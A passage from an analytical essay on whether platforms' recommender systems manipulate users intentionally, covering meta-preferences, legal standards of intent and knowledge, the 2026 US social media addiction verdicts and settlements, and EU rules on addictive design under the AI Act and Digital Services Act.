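Establishing intent wouldn't tell us whether a change in taste was bad. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that the only way to separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones is to learn what people want to want. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. Someone else may love a film and wish they didn't. If a recommender made each of them like these things more, only the first would welcome the change, though the effect on both would look much the same in the data.

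Ashton and Franklin object to the penalty that Carroll's earlier paper put on "unnatural" changes in taste. Comparing people's tastes with what they would have become under random recommendations shows how much the system changed them, but not whether people wanted the change. Ashton and Franklin would have a recommender ask users before showing them something likely to change their preferences, much as film classification warns viewers about violence. They describe manipulation as deliberate and done without the target's permission, though they don't think it has to be hidden.

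Their proposal would be hard to put into practice, because the software would have to predict how a video will change someone before it could ask the right question, and researchers can barely measure such changes afterwards. Ashton and Franklin also recognise that a recommender might first change what people want to want and then legitimately obtain their consent. Timing is another difficulty, since a viewer asked afterwards may be delighted with the extreme politics they have drifted into, while someone asked beforehand may refuse opera they would have come to love.

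Attention is easier to ask about. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender take the answer into account. They point out that a platform has a conflict of interest, since many people might give a lower number than the company would like.

### Foreseen harm and wilful ignorance

Most people don't use the word "intentionally" as Bratman does. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme after hearing that it will harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and just wants to make money. Asked whether he harmed the environment intentionally, 82% said yes. When the programme would help the environment and the chairman cared just as little, only 23% said he helped it intentionally.

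By Bratman's test, the chairman intended neither effect. Philosophers disagree about whether people's answers reflect the word's ordinary meaning or only a wish to blame him. Either way, people who hear that a company knew about compulsive use and carried on may well call the harm deliberate, even if it was a side effect.

The Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal law, has four grades for a defendant's state of mind. A company would act with purpose if it wanted its viewers to lose sleep, and with knowledge if it was practically certain that they would. It would be reckless if it knew of a serious and unjustified risk and ignored it, and negligent if it should have known of the risk but didn't. Only purpose closely matches Bratman's sense of intention, and a defendant can be liable for many offenses without it.

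A company might try to stay ignorant, but in *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court treated wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. To be wilfully blind, a defendant must believe that a fact is probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Meta's decision to stop its experiment on quitting Facebook might look like such a step, although Meta gave a scientific reason for stopping and already had some information from the pilot results. A company that has simply never measured its users' well-being is careless, which is less culpable than being wilfully blind.

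Laws that depend on what a company knew also give companies a reason not to investigate. The most damaging documents in the American cases mostly came from staff who had studied the problem, so a company that hired fewer researchers would have had less to hide. A duty to investigate would remove that advantage.

### What the American cases decided

A Los Angeles jury returned the first verdict in the addiction cases on 25 March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley or KGM, testified that her addiction began in childhood and made her mental health worse. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement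 to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026) reports that the jury also found the companies should have warned that their products could harm young users.

Neither negligence nor failure to warn requires intent to harm. Negligence means taking less care than a reasonable company would, and the duty to warn covers dangers that a company knew about or should have known about. To get punitive damages in California, a plaintiff must also prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. But the state's definition of malice includes despicable conduct in "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety, as well as conduct intended to injure. The jury could therefore punish Meta and YouTube without concluding that either meant to harm Kaley.

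According to the Associated Press's summary, the jury's view was that the companies designed their platforms "to hook young users without concern for their well-being". This isn't the wording of a legal test, but it separates the purpose of capturing attention from indifference to harm. That description is close to Baron's idea of manipulation, and the internal documents roughly support it.

The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused a new trial in early June. Meta and YouTube both filed notices of appeal in July, with their detailed arguments to follow. Two arguments the companies have already made don't depend on what anyone intended. Meta publicly objected to the verdict on causation, saying that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". YouTube argued at the trial that it isn't a social media platform, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta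 in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

No second jury in Los Angeles has considered the question. Another trial there, against Meta and Snap, reached jury selection. CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial* (2026) reports that Meta had settled with one plaintiff the week before and settled with the other by 30 October. Snap settled on 2 November, two days before opening statements were due. A case due for trial in August had also ended without a verdict. Kitson (2026), in *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta*, notes that settling early keeps executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view. The settlements therefore also reduce the evidence about intention.

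The New Mexico jury found against Meta a day before the Los Angeles verdict and set a penalty of $375 million. The combined penalty later reached $942 million, by Kitson's figures. The case was partly about sexual predators who used Meta's apps to reach children, so it is less relevant to whether recommenders hold people's attention too well. New Mexico's consumer-protection law reserves civil penalties for wilful violations, so state of mind matters more than in a negligence claim, although a company can wilfully mislead the public about a danger it never wanted to create.

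Most American laws against deceptive trading don't require proof of intent, but courts still treat it as key evidence. The legal scholar Lauren Willis, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, worries that this will make the laws hard to enforce when an algorithm chooses what each customer sees, since there is little precedent for what counts as an algorithm's intent.

Meta's largest payment in the addiction cases came without any finding. According to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), the settlement ended the Oakland trial in August 2026 and resolved the claims of 47 states. It also committed Meta to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. Kitson gives later totals of more than $18 billion and 52 attorneys general. The agreement came a day after Adam Mosseri testified and before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify. Meta might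 have settled because it expected to lose on intention, expected to lose on negligence, or wanted to end the bad publicity, and the size of the payment doesn't show which.

### Where does design end and editing begin?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects American companies from liability for what other people post, so Kaley's lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. The technology site Techdirt objects that claims about design are also claims about a platform's editorial choices, which the First Amendment protects. It argues that infinite scroll wouldn't hold anyone for long if every post were dull, so a jury that blames the scrolling is also blaming the posts and the company's selection of them.

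The objection is stronger for some features than for others. A court could stop Instagram from sending notifications at night without affecting which posts people can read. But ordering a less engaging ranking would change which posts people see first, and choosing what goes first is a large part of what editors do.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a feed that a platform compiles according to its own content standards as expression, but the majority left open whether the same applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. A company claiming free-speech protection therefore does best to describe its ranking as its own judgement about what is worth seeing. That description makes it harder for the company to avoid blame by calling the results an accident of software that merely predicted what people would click on. Both descriptions can be partly true, because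 real formulas combine predicted engagement with rules about quality.

### European rules about effects

The European Union's AI Act can ban a system for distorting people's behaviour even if the distortion was unintended. Its bans, which took effect in February 2025, cover techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour by impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An explanatory passage adds that the company need not have intended that harm. The European Commission's 2021 draft had required intention, banning systems that use subliminal techniques "in order to" distort a person's behaviour in a harmful way.

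Purpose still matters to some extent under Article 5 of the EU AI Act. One clause covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones, so a defendant could argue that its ranking formula is neither. A separate clause forbids exploiting vulnerabilities such as age, and it doesn't contain the word "purposefully". Both clauses apply whether distorting behaviour is the objective or only the effect. The second looks like the easier route against a feed that harms teenagers without anyone having planned it, though significant harm would still be hard to prove.

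The Commission has instead pursued feeds under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" their services create. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke this law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Act "makes platforms responsible for the effects they can have on their users". TikTok called the finding "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

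The Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Instagram and Facebook in July. It argued that Meta had not adequately assessed the risks of compulsive use and had disregarded available information about how long minors use its apps at night (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026)). American law mostly lacks this duty to investigate. Under it, a company gains nothing by avoiding finding out whether its product keeps children awake, because failing to look is itself a breach. The Commission also wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented".

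A third preliminary finding, on 6 November, concerns the ranking itself. The more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok's feed recommends, and the Commission thinks this can harm people when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, writes that this echoes two Amnesty International studies of how the feed can draw children towards depressive and suicidal content. The accusation describes an ordinary feedback loop, and the Commission doesn't have to show that anyone at TikTok intended unhappy teenagers to see more of these videos.

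All three findings remain preliminary, and the companies can still contest them. If the Commission confirms them, it can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Act allows such fines only for intentional or negligent breaches, so a fine requires fault but not intent.

In *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Julian Morgan doubts that the cases would survive in court. Morgan accepts that the harm is real but argues that a public authority may punish a company only under a rule whose requirements the company could have foreseen. The articles on systemic risk don't define addictive design or mention autoplay. The Commission could have published guidelines on addictive design first, as it did on protecting minors. The objection is especially serious for a rule about effects, because a company can break such a rule in good faith and needs to know in advance what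 it must do. The Commission could answer that it told Meta what to change before imposing any fine.

The final decision against X came about 17 months after the preliminary findings. At the same pace, decisions on addictive design would come around July 2027 for TikTok and December 2027 for Meta, with appeals after that. Morgan suspects the Commission is really hoping to negotiate design changes.

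New legislation might make the rules clearer. In autumn 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act. According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), the term "addictive design" appears for the first time in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text. The Digital Fairness Act would turn the existing directive on unfair commercial practices into a directly applicable regulation and add nearly twenty new obligations (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on it. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), Sibony, Esposito and colleagues see significant advances in the act but want parts of the text clarified.

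The European Commission wants users to be able to switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). The effect would depend on how visible the switch is. Few people use most of the controls that platforms offer, but most participants in Allcott's experiment used the time limits they were given.

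### Which rules ask about state of mind?

Financial regulators also disagree about whether intention matters. Market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom, as Carroll and colleagues note, so the same trading algorithm could break the rules in London but not in New York. The table compares these rules with those for recommenders.

| Rule | Intent | Knowledge |
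|---|---|---|
| Market manipulation, United States | Required | Not enough alone |
| AI Act, 2021 draft on subliminal techniques | Required | Not enough alone |
| Punitive damages for malice, California | Intent to injure is enough but not essential | Conscious disregard of safety is enough if the conduct is despicable |
| Failure to warn, California | Not required | Required, but "should have known" is enough |
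| Negligence, California | Not required | Not required if a reasonable company would have foreseen the harm |
| AI Act, Article 5 as adopted | Effect is enough, though some techniques must be purposeful | Not required for the effect |
| Digital Services Act, duty to assess and reduce risks | Not required | Not required, since the company has to find out |
| Market manipulation, United Kingdom | Not required | Not required |

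These rules offer little protection against a deliberate change in someone's taste. If a platform used an influence path to lead Eric from *The Matrix* to *The Notebook*, its intention would be plain from the software, and he probably wouldn't notice the change. But he would have no injury that a negligence claim could compensate, and nothing close to the significant harm that Article 5 requires. If a film studio had secretly paid for the recommendation, he could complain about hidden advertising, but not about his new liking for romances. A teenager who lies awake scrolling may have a much better case, even if the company never considered her sleep.
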